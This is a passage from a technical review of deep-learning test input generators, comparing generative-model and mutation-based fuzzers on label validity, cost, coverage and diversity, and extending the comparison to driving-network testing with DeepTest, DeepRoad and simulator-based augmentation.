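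In the CIFAR-10 run with the diffusion model and the large step, the classifier correctly classified 87 of the 100 starting pictures. The search changed its answer for all 87, so a plain count of failures would be 87. Both assessors found a recognisable object in 54 of the results, and 37 of those still showed the expected class.

The next table gives the same four numbers for every run with the large step, in this order: usable starting pictures, failures, valid failures, and valid failures with the expected label.

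| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 99, 73, 36 | 99, 96, 67, 42 | 87, 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 66, 26, 8 | 84, 83, 30, 15 | 95, 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 39, 12, 4 | 69, 69, 22, 5 | 87, 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14, 14, 14, 9 | 85, 85, 71, 23 | 87, 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25, 25, 20, 15 | 99, 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 73, 63 |

Over all fifteen runs, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 failures, or 33%. The diffusion model was clearly the best on photographs and the worst on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it did badly on MNIST digits because small, uniform pictures give it too little detail to work with, and because it had to adapt from colour to greyscale. The VAE redrew ImageNet photographs so poorly that the classifier recognised only 14 of the teddy bears, which left few searches to run.

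On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model preserved 37 labels and the GAN preserved 5, a ratio of 7.4. The paper's text reports up to 32 times as many, but 32 seems to be the difference between the two counts.

With the small step, people confirmed 271 of 715 failures, or 38%. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across all the models that larger steps harm validity or labels, and the overall figures are roughly consistent with this. The diffusion model on SVHN is an exception. With the small step, 15 of its 66 failures were valid and had the expected label, compared with only 4 of 95 with the large step.

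The pizza results also cast doubt on the perfect score of feature perturbations in the earlier study. Both studies used the BigGAN generator and kept its values within an observed range. In Riccio and Tonella's test, all 20 pizza images were valid and kept their label, whereas in the newer benchmark 44 of the 86 valid images kept theirs. The tools alter different parts of the generator and were tested on different networks, which may explain some of the gap. The answer options may explain more of it, because the newer survey listed pizza alongside the eight classes the classifier most often predicted instead.

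Some labels may have been wrong before the search began. Only the classifier checked whether a starting picture showed the requested class, so a shapeless brown object could enter the search labelled as a teddy bear. Any such picture would later count as a case where the search had failed to preserve the label.

### What the models cost to train and run

Maryam and colleagues trained each model on a single consumer graphics card and measured how long it needed per picture.

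| Dataset | VAE: training, time per picture | GAN: training, time per picture | Diffusion model: training, time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 min, 0.27 ms | 9 min, 0.7 ms | 6.8 h, 961 ms |
| SVHN | 1.6 h, 4.1 ms | 1.4 h, 1.8 ms | 9.5 h, 1,213 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 h, 2.5 ms | 7.5 h, 1.7 ms | 6.0 h, 1,903 ms |
| ImageNet | 42 h, 11.9 ms | 15 days, 20.7 ms | 30 min, 1,946 ms |

The diffusion model's training times are misleadingly short because the researchers adapted a public model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, instead of training one from scratch. They trained it for five passes through each dataset. For ImageNet this took only half an hour because they adapted it to just two classes, compared with 15 days for a GAN that covers all thousand. A developer who tests a network for medical scans may not find a public model that already generates such images.

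The diffusion search is slow because it needs many pictures for each test. On CIFAR-10 with the large step, it took 14.2 rounds on average. At 25 pictures per round and 1.9 seconds per picture, that is about 11 minutes per failure. The GAN search needed 25.8 rounds but took only about one second in total.

The diffusion model takes about 26 minutes to generate each useful test, meaning a failure that people confirmed, and the GAN takes 15 seconds. But the GAN requires more human effort. A developer would look at 69 of its failures to find 5 useful ones, or about 14 for each, compared with fewer than 3 for the diffusion model. If inspecting a picture takes ten seconds, the GAN still takes less time in total, though human inspection makes up a much larger share of it.

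Steering a diffusion model with gradients reduces the computation needed to generate tests. Weissl and colleagues compared their own gradient-based HyNeA with *GIFTbench*, a tool by Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues that combines pretrained generative models with a genetic search. On ImageNet, HyNeA needed 561 to 864 trillion arithmetic operations per test, depending on the tested network, and GIFTbench needed 2,978 to 7,387 trillion. On faces, Mimicry's smaller GAN needed much less computation than both, at 199 trillion operations, but almost none of its tests changed the network's answer.

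### Comparing the two large studies

The two studies calculate their validity percentages differently. Riccio and Tonella removed disputed pictures first. Maryam and colleagues also say they excluded disputed pictures, but they divided by all the failures, so a disputed picture lowers the percentage as much as an invalid one. For CIFAR-10, 54 of the 87 pictures were valid (62%), and the assessors disagreed on an unknown number of the other 33.

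Leaving out the pictures that assessors disagreed on matters most on SVHN, where Riccio and Tonella's assessors disagreed on 24% to 32% of each tool's pictures. If those pictures stay in the total, validity falls from 96% to 70% for DLFuzz, which still leads, and from 90% to 67% for SINVAD. Two assessors are most likely to disagree on ambiguous pictures, so leaving these out favours tools that produce many of them.

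Maryam and colleagues showed that a diffusion model makes better tests from photographs than a GAN or a VAE does, but they didn't compare it with DLFuzz or any other pixel-changing fuzzer. Riccio and Tonella included DLFuzz, but no diffusion model. Their ImageNet test was also too small to separate the leading tools, with DLFuzz and feature perturbations each producing 20 valid images of pizza.

Both studies are also weak evidence about other classes. Closing the lower loop of a 5 makes it a 6, but fewer digits look like a 0, so a study of fives may overstate how easily digits in general change into others. Of the two ImageNet classes tested with the diffusion model, 86% of the valid pizza images kept their label with the large step, compared with 56% of the valid teddy bear images.

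### Human checks in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies support the idea that closeness to a known picture protects the label. *DILLEMA* (2025) presents a tool that alters existing pictures using a diffusion model and a language model. Assessors checked 300 altered ImageNet photographs, and all but one (99.7%) had kept their label. That figure isn't comparable with the rates in the two larger studies, because this study sampled from everything the tool generated, not just the failures. The rate among failures may not be much lower, however. If a network misclassified a quarter of the photographs, one changed label in 300 would make only about 1% of its apparent failures false.

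Smaller objects were more easily lost. In driving scenes altered by the same tool, pedestrians were still present in 11 of the 13 pictures on which assessors agreed (84.6%), though this is a small sample.

HyNeA, which also stays close to its starting picture, kept the label more often than Mimicry and GIFTbench did. People also rated its pictures as more realistic, giving them an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for Mimicry and 0.44 for GIFTbench. The assessors often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

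Weissl and colleagues showed people only four different GIFTbench pictures, two pizzas and two teddy bears. Their label preservation score of 46% for that tool is well below the 68% that the 2025 benchmark implies, where people confirmed 109 of the diffusion model's 160 failures from the same two classes with the large step. The benchmark result deserves more weight because its sample is larger.

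Being close to the starting picture doesn't help if that picture is bad. Merabishvili and colleagues screened their GAN's pictures automatically before showing them to people. The classifier had to be confident about the starting picture, and the final picture had to be very similar to it (a structural similarity of 0.95). Without truncation, people still rejected 14 of 25 MNIST failures and 12 of 25 CIFAR-10 failures that had passed this screening. A badly drawn 7 can meet both conditions because a classifier may be confident about a shape that people can't read.

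An automatic measure can do better at comparing whole sets of pictures. Weissl and colleagues varied HyNeA's learning rate and compared human realism ratings with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the features of generated pictures are from those of real ones. The rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82. The distance can therefore help a developer choose a setting for the tool, but it doesn't identify which pictures to throw away.

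*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) presents HiL-TV, a validator that uses active learning, which means it selects pictures for a person to label and learns from the answers. The researchers compared it with two other validators at several levels of labelling effort, on pictures derived from CIFAR-10 and on an industrial dataset. Two people from outside the research team labelled the industrial pictures. The researchers believe this is the first comparison of such validators on industrial data.

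## Does generation yield more diverse tests and higher coverage?

Fuzzers that use a generative model have usually reached higher coverage than fuzzers that change pixels directly, although several of the comparisons gave the generative tool an advantage. Higher coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests are more diverse or expose more failures. Whether generated tests are more diverse depends on the measure, and nearly every study uses a different one.

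### A direct comparison of four tools

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared two tools that change pixels, DeepHunter and DeepFault, with two that use generative models, SINVAD and AdvGAN. Like SUNTest, DeepFault looks for neurons that tend to be active when the network is wrong. It then changes a seed's pixels to activate those neurons more strongly. AdvGAN trains a generator to produce a pattern of small pixel changes and adds that pattern to the seed.

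All four tools therefore need seeds. SINVAD mutates them in a latent space, and AdvGAN is really a mutation-based tool that learns how to mutate them. The study can't show how a seedless fuzzer such as CIT4DNN compares with DeepHunter.

The tested networks were LeNet-5 for MNIST, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet, each with ten groups of 100 correctly classified test images as seeds. The researchers measured naturalness by the LPIPS distance between a test and its seed, where a lower distance counts as more natural. They measured diversity by the standard deviation of the size of the change, calculated as an L2 distance.

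| Tool | Dataset | Seeds with a failure | Tests that failed | LPIPS | Mean size of change | Standard deviation | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | MNIST | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 2.50 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| DeepHunter | CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 | 4.47 | 1.81 | 46 |
| DeepHunter | ImageNet | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 | 12.26 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | MNIST | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
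| DeepFault | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| DeepFault | ImageNet | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 | 0.30 | 743 |
| AdvGAN | MNIST | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 | 0.52 | 16 |
| AdvGAN | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 | 0.72 | 25 |
| AdvGAN | ImageNet | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.10 | 60 |
| SINVAD | MNIST | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 | 1.45 | 58 |
| SINVAD | CIFAR-10 | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 | 4.93 | 87 |
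| SINVAD | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | infinite | 0 | 540 |

SINVAD's 100% failure rate on ImageNet is meaningless because its VAE could not handle such large photographs and produced invalid images, some completely black, for which almost any answer counted as a failure. Excluding that result, AdvGAN found failures from the most seeds on MNIST, and DeepFault did so on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The generative tools therefore had the advantage only on MNIST, which has the simplest images. Even on MNIST, some of SINVAD's failures were probably correct answers, since only 58% of its valid failures there kept their label in Riccio and Tonella's study.

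DeepHunter found a failure from 72% of the CIFAR-10 seeds, but only 6% of its tests failed, so it must have made at least 12 mutants per seed on average. DeepFault and AdvGAN appear to have made one. More attempts per seed make it easier to find at least one failure, so the 72% rate makes DeepHunter look more effective than it is.

The size of SINVAD's changes had the highest standard deviation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that its tests were the most diverse there. But its changes were by far the largest, and larger changes tend to vary more in absolute size. As a share of the mean, the standard deviation was higher for DeepHunter (26% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10) than for SINVAD (15% and 17%).

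The size of a change is a poor guide to diversity. A fuzzer that brightens every picture by a different amount would have a high standard deviation in change size, while one that rotates the first picture, blurs the second and darkens the third would have a standard deviation of zero if the three changes were equally large.

The naturalness measure has a similar problem, because a realistic 7 in someone else's handwriting is further from its seed than a slightly noisy copy and so counts as less natural. Merabishvili and colleagues also used LPIPS, but treated larger distances between generated pictures as a sign of diversity, so a large distance can count against a tool in one study and in its favour in another.

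The running times also depend on the set-up. The researchers timed each tool on only ten seeds, and SINVAD's time includes training its VAE. With thousands of seeds, the training time per image would be much smaller.

### GenFuzzer's coverage gains

Mzoughi and colleagues did not compare the coverage that the tools reached. An early claim that generative models raise coverage came from Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2023), in *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI*, who present GenFuzzer. It replaces the main object in a photograph:

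1. Choose a seed with a known class and a caption, such as a dog in the back seat of a car.
2. Use a segmentation network to mask the dog.
3. Write a prompt by replacing "dog" in the caption with another class, such as "panda".
4. Have Stable Diffusion repaint the masked area to match the prompt.
5. Discard the picture if its fidelity score is too low.
6. Keep it if it raises coverage.

GenFuzzer repeats this for every other class, so a seed from a ten-class dataset gives up to nine new pictures. Each picture belongs to the class named in the prompt, provided Stable Diffusion draws that object. The background comes from the seed, so GenFuzzer combines mutation and generation.

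The share of pictures that pass step 5 depends heavily on which score is used. For animal photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, 92% passed by the Fréchet Inception Distance, 58% by CLIP and 49% by structural similarity. Structural similarity compares the new picture with the seed, so it penalises replacing a dog with a panda even if the panda looks perfect. CLIP compares the new picture with the prompt, so it better checks whether the right object is present.

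The coverage experiment compared GenFuzzer with only one other fuzzer, which added Gaussian noise. Each cell gives the coverage of the initial test set, the noise fuzzer and GenFuzzer, in that order.

| Coverage measure | COCO, VGG19 | CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | Leaves, All-ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-driven | 40.3%, 29.0%, 43.8% | 21.1%, 5.1%, 45.1% | 42.9%, 37.5%, 68.8% |
| K-multisection | 2.6%, 14.6%, 16.7% | 13.8%, 14.3%, 21.2% | 19.6%, 19.9%, 35.2% |
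| Boundary | 13.7%, 13.3%, 31.8% | 1.6%, 0%, 0.7% | 11.7%, 21.7%, 42.6% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 22.2%, 18.1%, 38.9% | 1.3%, 0%, 1.5% | 49.6%, 35.8%, 69.2% |
| Neuron | 5.9%, 4.9%, 13.2% | 54.9%, 47.0%, 67.2% | 25.4%, 8.3%, 32.9% |

Importance-driven coverage considers only the neurons that contribute most to the network's outputs. It is unrelated to Input Distribution Coverage, although both are abbreviated IDC.

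GenFuzzer reached the highest coverage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Missaoui and colleagues write that they added the new tests to the initial set, but they can't have calculated these values on the combined set. Adding an image to a test set can't lower its coverage, yet 11 of the 15 values for noise and one of GenFuzzer's are below the initial value. The values probably describe the new tests alone.

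After the CLIP filter, GenFuzzer had 1,596 images left for COCO, 1,232 for Leaves and 226 for CIFAR-10, while the noise fuzzer had 450, 277 and 7. If the researchers used these sets for the comparison, part of GenFuzzer's lead comes from having 3.5 to 32 times as many images.

Noise is also a weak baseline because it can't move, rotate or blur the main object, as DeepHunter can. The experiment supports the claim that replacing objects activates more of a network than adding noise does, but it doesn't show that GenFuzzer beats a good mutation-based fuzzer.

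### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Even a fair coverage gain is useful only if coverage is related to something a developer wants. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by deliberately raising neuron coverage and measuring what else changed.

They started with two standard attacks, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent, which find small pixel changes that mislead a network. They then added a term that rewards even activation within each layer. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the algorithm looks for the change δ that minimises

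c · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ KL(out_l(x + δ), U), summed over the chosen layers l

The loss L is low when the attack misleads the network, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the layer's activations and a uniform distribution U. The divergence is about 0.45 if four neurons account for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of a layer's activity, and 0 if each accounts for 25%. A larger λ therefore pushes up the activations of inactive neurons, which raises neuron coverage. The KL term evens out the activations for a single picture but does not make the pictures differ from one another.

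Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each, using eight networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and driving. They calculated how strongly neuron coverage correlated with three properties:

- Defects found: the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded.
- Naturalness: the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance. The Inception Score is high when a classifier is confident about each picture and the set contains many classes.
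- Even outputs: Pielou's evenness of the predicted classes, −Σ p_c ln p_c / ln C, where p_c is the share of predictions for class c and C is the number of classes. With ten classes, it is 1 if the network predicts each class equally often, about 0.30 if it splits its predictions equally between two classes, and 0 if it always predicts the same class.

They had 64 results for each property and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

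| Property | Strongly positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Even outputs | 3 | 21 |

The result is clearest for naturalness, where more than two-thirds of the correlations were unfavourable. According to the abstract, higher coverage also leads to fewer detected defects, but the evidence for this is weaker. Averaged over the networks, seven of the eight correlations between coverage and defects fell within ±0.10, which indicates almost no relationship.

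Attack success fell from 65% with λ = 0 to 35% with λ = 100,000. But increasing λ also reduces the relative weight of the attack's goal, so success could fall even if coverage itself did no harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and do not claim causation.

GenFuzzer's higher neuron coverage on COCO (13.2%, compared with 4.9% for noise) is therefore not evidence that it finds more failures. The same applies to the high neuron coverage reported in FuzzGAN's abstract.

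### A coverage measure that responds to diversity

One reaction to these results is to look for a better coverage measure. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, propose neural coverage (NLC), the criterion that NSGen later outperformed. Instead of asking whether each neuron passes a threshold, NLC measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary over the test set. For a layer of m neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all variances and covariances:

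NLC_layer = (1/m²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|

The total is the sum over all layers. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two pictures produce the outputs (0, 0) and (2, 2). Each neuron has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1, so the layer's value is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Adding ten copies of each picture leaves it at 1, but adding a picture with the outputs (4, 4) to the original pair raises it to about 2.67. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 1 would already be 100% after the second picture, so the third would not change it.

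Yuan and colleagues tested the criterion on three sets of pictures whose order of diversity was known: the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures, 10,000 noisy copies of 100 of those pictures, and 100,000 noisy copies of the same 100. A useful measure of diversity should rank the original test set first. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage that the training data had already reached on a ResNet50.

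| Criterion | 10,000 real pictures | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 2.15 points | 2.52 points | 4.54 points |
| K-multisection coverage (k = 100) | 8.52 points | 26.96 points | 28.37 points |
| Boundary coverage | 0 points | 1.75 points | 4.85 points |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

All three older measures rank the real test set last. Noisy copies of 100 pictures score more than three times as high on k-multisection coverage as 10,000 different photographs. NLC ranks the real test set first on all three image classifiers and both datasets that the researchers tried.

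NLC still responds somewhat to quantity. Ten times as many copies of the same 100 pictures raised it from 0.05 to 0.47. This may be because NLC only updates when its value rises, so random increases accumulate without decreases to offset them.

In another experiment, the researchers used BigGAN as the network under test and gave it 32,000 latent vectors spread evenly over the CIFAR-10 classes. Removing half of the vectors from every class lowered NLC from 1,052 to 776. Removing half of the classes also left 16,000 vectors but lowered NLC to 281. A criterion that counts patterns of the most active neuron in each layer gave almost the same result for both reduced sets, 15,843 and 15,779.

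Yuan and colleagues also used the criteria to guide a mutation-based fuzzer on ImageNet, with 1,000 seeds and at most 10,000 iterations. They measured the diversity of failures by counting the classes that the network wrongly predicted.

| Guidance | Failures | Classes wrongly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 6,448 | 595 |
| Neuron coverage | 3,309 | 672 |
| TensorFuzz's distance criterion | 7,902 | 708 |
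| NLC | 9,975 | 732 |

NLC found the most failures and the most classes. It found three times as many failures as neuron coverage, but only 60 more classes. Random mutation found almost twice as many failures as neuron coverage, but fewer classes. The random fuzzer also skipped the limits on pixel changes, so some of its failures may be unrecognisable images. A mutation-based fuzzer with better guidance can therefore find more diverse failures without a generative model.

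### Walking within one class at a time

Yuan, Pang and Wang also studied how to make the mutations themselves more diverse. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) assumes that pictures of each class lie on a separate manifold. It defines validity (α) as the share of tests that lie on any of these manifolds, and diversity (β) as the share of the manifolds that the tests cover. Validity in this sense does not depend on human judgement.

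Their main theoretical result limits α for a generator with one continuous latent space:

α ≤ exp( −(D / 2L) · √(2 ln(Kβ)) )

K is the number of manifolds, D is the smallest distance between two of them, and L limits how fast the image can change as the latent vector changes. If a generator produces both dogs and cars from one continuous latent space, some latent vectors must produce images that show neither. These images take up more of the latent space when the classes are further apart.

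Yuan and colleagues conclude that α must be negligible for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. However, the number of classes matters less than the ratio D/2L. With full coverage (β = 1) and a ratio of 0.1, the limit is 81% for ten classes and 69% for a thousand. With a ratio of 1, the limits are 12% and 2%, respectively. The argument that the ratio is large for ImageNet is only qualitative, namely that cars and dogs look less alike than two white digits on a black background.

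The result also doesn't apply to a generator that receives the class as an input. Such a generator can treat each manifold separately, so K is effectively 1 and the limit rises to 100%. The result is an objection to tools such as SINVAD, whose VAE covers all classes with one latent space, but not to a fuzzer with a class-conditional GAN like FuzzGAN's.

Yuan and colleagues' own tool, DeepWalk, uses a class-conditional GAN. It finds each seed's latent vector without an encoder by adjusting a random vector until the generator reproduces the seed. It then moves the vector in directions that resemble earlier successful steps. At least one in five new vectors is instead sampled at random, which makes DeepWalk partly generation-based.

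DeepWalk keeps a picture if it improves the chosen objective, such as coverage, and if the generator is no more sensitive at the picture's latent vector than at the most sensitive seed. It limits sensitivity because high sensitivity, where a tiny step in latent space changes the picture a great deal, often occurs in the gaps between manifolds.

Yuan and colleagues compared DeepWalk with four mutation-based fuzzers, including DeepSmart, which changes one ninth of an image at a time. They used ten networks, with 100 classes of ImageNet or all of CIFAR-10, and gave every tool the training images as seeds. The table shows the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet after six hours. The first three rows are percentages, and NLC guided the runs in the last row.

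| | Seeds alone | DeepWalk | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz | DeepSmart | DeepTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 59.7 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| K-multisection coverage | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Boundary coverage | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures | – | 65,387 | 22,311 | 4,979 | 29,336 | 4,001 |

Across ten networks and five coverage measures, DeepWalk reached the highest coverage in 47 of 50 cases. DeepHunter had the highest coverage in the other three, all on k-multisection coverage. This is much better evidence than GenFuzzer's because the comparison includes real mutation-based fuzzers, but it also has weaknesses.

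The most important caveat is that Yuan and colleagues removed the rival tools' pictures that had pixels outside the permitted range of 0 to 255. These made up between 41% and 77% of the rival tools' ImageNet pictures. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that clipping the pixels to the range would be an easy fix. On a CIFAR-10 network with NLC as guidance, removing the pictures cut DeepSmart's failures from 19,196 to 10,196, while DeepWalk had 21,675. Many of the removed pictures might still have been failures after clipping, so DeepWalk could have produced anywhere from 13% more failures than DeepSmart to slightly more than twice as many.

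The six hours also don't include training the GAN, which took a day for ImageNet. On VGG16, the reported neuron coverage of all four competing methods is 4 to 10 points below that of the seeds alone. As with GenFuzzer, this can't happen if the new tests were added to the seeds, so it's unclear what these figures measure.

Yuan and colleagues left two earlier generative tools out of the comparison because the tools produced only patches of colour on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. So the experiment shows the benefit of a class-conditional latent space over transforming pictures, but doesn't compare DeepWalk with other uses of generative models.

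### Three kinds of diversity

These studies use "diversity" to mean at least three things. Tests can differ in their visible features, in the network's internal response, and in the failures they cause. A test set can do well on one of these and badly on the others, as shown by an invented example with three sets of six images of the digit 7. In it, active neurons are those that neuron coverage would count, and fault types are pairs of labels, as in SUNTest's evaluation.

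| Test set | Different shapes of 7 | Active neurons, out of 10 | Fault types |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: six clean sevens in different handwriting | 6 | 5 | 1 (7 → 1) |
| B: one seven under six patterns of noise | 1 | 9 | 2 (7 → 3, 7 → 8) |
| C: three sevens, each altered slightly in two ways | 3 | 6 | 4 (7 → 1, 7 → 2, 7 → 4, 7 → 9) |

Set A ranks first on visible features but last on network behaviour and fault types. Set B ranks first on network behaviour and last on visible features. Set C exposes the most fault types but does not rank first on either of the other measures. If the noise in set B ranged from faint to heavy, B could also rank first on the standard deviation used by Mzoughi and colleagues, even though all six of its pictures show the same 7.

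Which of the three measures is best depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier can handle unusual handwriting needs set A, even if it exposes only one type of fault. One who wants to find the range of mistakes the network can make would prefer set C. Set B has the weakest case because network behaviour matters mainly as a sign of something else, and neuron coverage has proved unreliable as that sign.

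### Which approach leads on each measure

| Measure | Best result | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Visible features | CIT4DNN, which has no seeds, filled more cells on maps of digit features than DeepHyperion-CS | A seedless generator against a fuzzer that transforms pictures |
| Network behaviour | DeepWalk had higher coverage than four mutation-based fuzzers in 47 of 50 cases | Equal numbers of tests, with a criterion such as NLC as the measure |
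| Kinds of failure | SUNTest led among mutation-based fuzzers, and LATTE among tools with generative models | SUNTest against LATTE on the same network |

The case that generation yields more diverse tests is strongest for visible features, because a covering array spreads tests over the latent space by design. The leading tool for network behaviour combines latent-space mutation with random sampling, so its results don't show how much each contributes.

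Neither approach clearly finds more kinds of failure than the other. The SUNTest and LATTE results come from separate experiments with different seeds, test budgets and oracles, so their counts can't be compared.

A fair comparison would run a seedless generator, a latent-space tool and a fuzzer such as DeepHunter on the same network, with the same number of tests from each. People would then have to remove images with no clear label and correct any wrong labels among the rest before counting fault types.

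## Does the comparison carry over to driving systems?

The comparison only partly carries over to driving systems. A generative model can move the road in a picture, much as it can turn one digit into another, and the safest methods again keep part of the original picture. But developers care about whole drives, and a network's errors on single pictures only moderately predict which changes will make a car crash.

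### An expected angle instead of a label

Many driving networks take a picture from a front-facing camera and return a steering angle. No single angle is correct, because a car can safely drive slightly to the left or right of the ideal line. A fuzzer therefore needs a metamorphic relation with a tolerance, such as "fog should not change the steering angle by more than 10 degrees". Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms but makes the fuzzer more likely to miss dangerous changes in steering.

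Object detectors need a similar compromise because they can return thousands of candidate objects for one picture. When Weissl and colleagues applied HyNeA to detectors, they considered only the five most confident detections.

The relation, that the correct steering stays the same when the image is changed, must also be true. Adding fog doesn't move the road, but rotating the image by 30 degrees changes where the road seems to lead. Snow may require different steering on the same road because the tyres have less grip.

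### DeepTest's rain and fog

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had done well in Udacity's public self-driving competition. Its fuzzer applies the same image transformations as DeepHunter, except noise, and adds rain and fog with Photoshop filters. A guided search then combines transformations two at a time and keeps the images that raise neuron coverage. From 100 seeds, 254 guided images reached 88% neuron coverage on part of the Chauffeur network, while 7,000 unguided images reached 75%.

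DeepTest compares the network's angle θ for an altered picture with the human label y for the original. The network passes if

(y − θ)² ≤ λ · MSE

where MSE is its mean squared error on the unaltered pictures. The main results use λ = 5. Tian and colleagues scale the angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the car's maximum. If Chauffeur's MSE of 0.06 uses that scale, a squared error of up to 0.30 passes, which is about 13.7 degrees. Epoch has an MSE of 0.10, so it can be wrong by 17.7 degrees. The less accurate network gets the more lenient test.

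For single transformations such as rotation, DeepTest adds a second condition. It counts failures only at strengths that keep the network's MSE within ε of its original value. This excludes large rotations, for which the original steering angle is no longer correct. But it also excludes any harmless change that the network handles badly on most images, which a developer would want to know about.

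With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest found 6,339 inconsistencies.

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Nearly two-thirds of the 6,339 cases come from one network in fog, so the total mostly reflects a single weakness. The counts also depend heavily on the tolerance, λ. For single transformations, they fall from 23,391 when λ = 1 to 3 when λ = 10. Tian and colleagues reviewed the 6,339 cases and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms.

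### DeepRoad's learned weather

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's fog looks like smoke over a dimmed photograph and its rain like a group of drawn lines. If a network fails on such a picture, the cause may be the unrealistic picture rather than a flaw in the network.

DeepRoad learns the weather from real videos instead. It uses UNIT, a model that combines VAEs with GANs. One encoder handles sunny pictures and another handles snowy ones, and both map into the same latent space. Each kind of weather also has its own generator. To add snow to a sunny picture x, DeepRoad encodes it as sunny and decodes it as snowy:

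x_snow = G_snow(E_sunny(x))

This method leaves the latent vector unchanged and switches the decoder, whereas latent-space mutation changes the vector. Training doesn't require pictures of the same place in both kinds of weather. One training goal is to recover the original picture after translating it to snow and back, which makes the model less likely to lose the shape of the road. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Udacity's sunny pictures and on YouTube frames, 1,000 of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain.

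The relation is |N(x) − N(x_snow)| ≤ ε, where N(x) is the steering angle the network predicts for image x. Like DLFuzz, DeepRoad compares the network only with itself, so a network that makes the same error on both images passes. The table shows the number of inconsistencies at four values of ε.

| Weather and network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
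| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn's results in rain are suspicious. All 5,279 predicted steering angles changed by more than 40 degrees, although the car's steering range is 50 degrees if DeepRoad measures angles as DeepTest does. Autumn uses the apparent motion between frames, but DeepRoad translates each frame separately. The generated frames may therefore flicker as real video would not, and Autumn may have reacted to the flicker.

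DeepTest and DeepRoad both tested Chauffeur on images of rain, but their results don't show which images are harder for the network, because they count failures differently. DeepTest's 650 cases are steering angles more than roughly 14 degrees from a human label, while DeepRoad's 710 are angles more than 10 degrees from the network's output on the original image. Zhang and colleagues checked the realism of DeepRoad's images only by looking at them themselves.

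### New scenery inside a simulator

DeepTest and DeepRoad use recorded pictures, so the network's outputs never move a car. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, put the image generator inside a driving simulator. The simulator draws the road, the generator changes the conditions (from a sunny day to dusk, for example), and the network steers using the changed picture. The simulator then moves the car using its own physics and draws the next picture.

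In simulation, a failure means that the car leaves its lane or hits something, so the oracle needs no tolerance for the steering angle. The generated image must still show the same road as the simulator. If it shows a left bend where the simulator has a straight road, a network that follows the image correctly will drive off the road.

Baresi and colleagues compared three ways of editing a picture with a diffusion model:

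- Instruction-editing gives the model the whole picture and a command such as "change season to autumn". The model can redraw anything, including the road.
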